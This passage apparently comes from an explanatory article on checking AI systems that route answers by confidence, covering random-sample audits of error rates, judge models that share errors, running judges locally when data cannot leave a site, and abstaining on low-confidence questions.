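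Suppose a system accepts 10,000 confident answers and 800 are wrong. A random audit of 500 would include about 40 of the errors. Correcting them would leave 760, so the audit would hardly improve the answers. But it would give an estimated error rate of about 8%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is precise enough to show that the system exceeds a 5% limit.

The operator could then raise the cutoff, send whole subjects to the strong model, or retrain the weak one. If the remaining errors score as high as the right answers, raising the cutoff won't help, and the operator needs a different score or must check every answer.

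The audit's accuracy depends on how well the sample is marked. If the judge misses 30% of the confident errors because it shares them, it will find only 28 of the 40, and the estimated error rate will be 5.6% instead of 8%. People should therefore mark at least part of the sample, which is practical with 500 answers even when marking all 10,000 is not.

### When the questions cannot leave the building

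Some systems can't use an outside model, whatever its price. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own computers, and a device may have no internet connection. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a rover on Mars, where querying a model on Earth would be extremely slow and expensive.

The second model can run locally, and it doesn't have to be larger than the generator. Gorbett and Jana ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, including those with judges about the same size as the generator. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at the precision they used, so two would not fit at once. The computer could generate a batch of answers, then replace the generator with the judge to score them. That would suit overnight checks of stored answers better than a live conversation.

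If a system can't use a second model, it can abstain when its confidence is low. Chuang and colleagues tested this by removing the right option from half of the questions in two multiple-choice tests, so that any option the model chose would be wrong. Self-REF detected these questions better than four other confidence scores did, without any training on such questions.

A system that relies only on its own confidence will accept wrong answers it is confident in. Local staff can estimate how many there are by grading a random sample, without sending any data outside.
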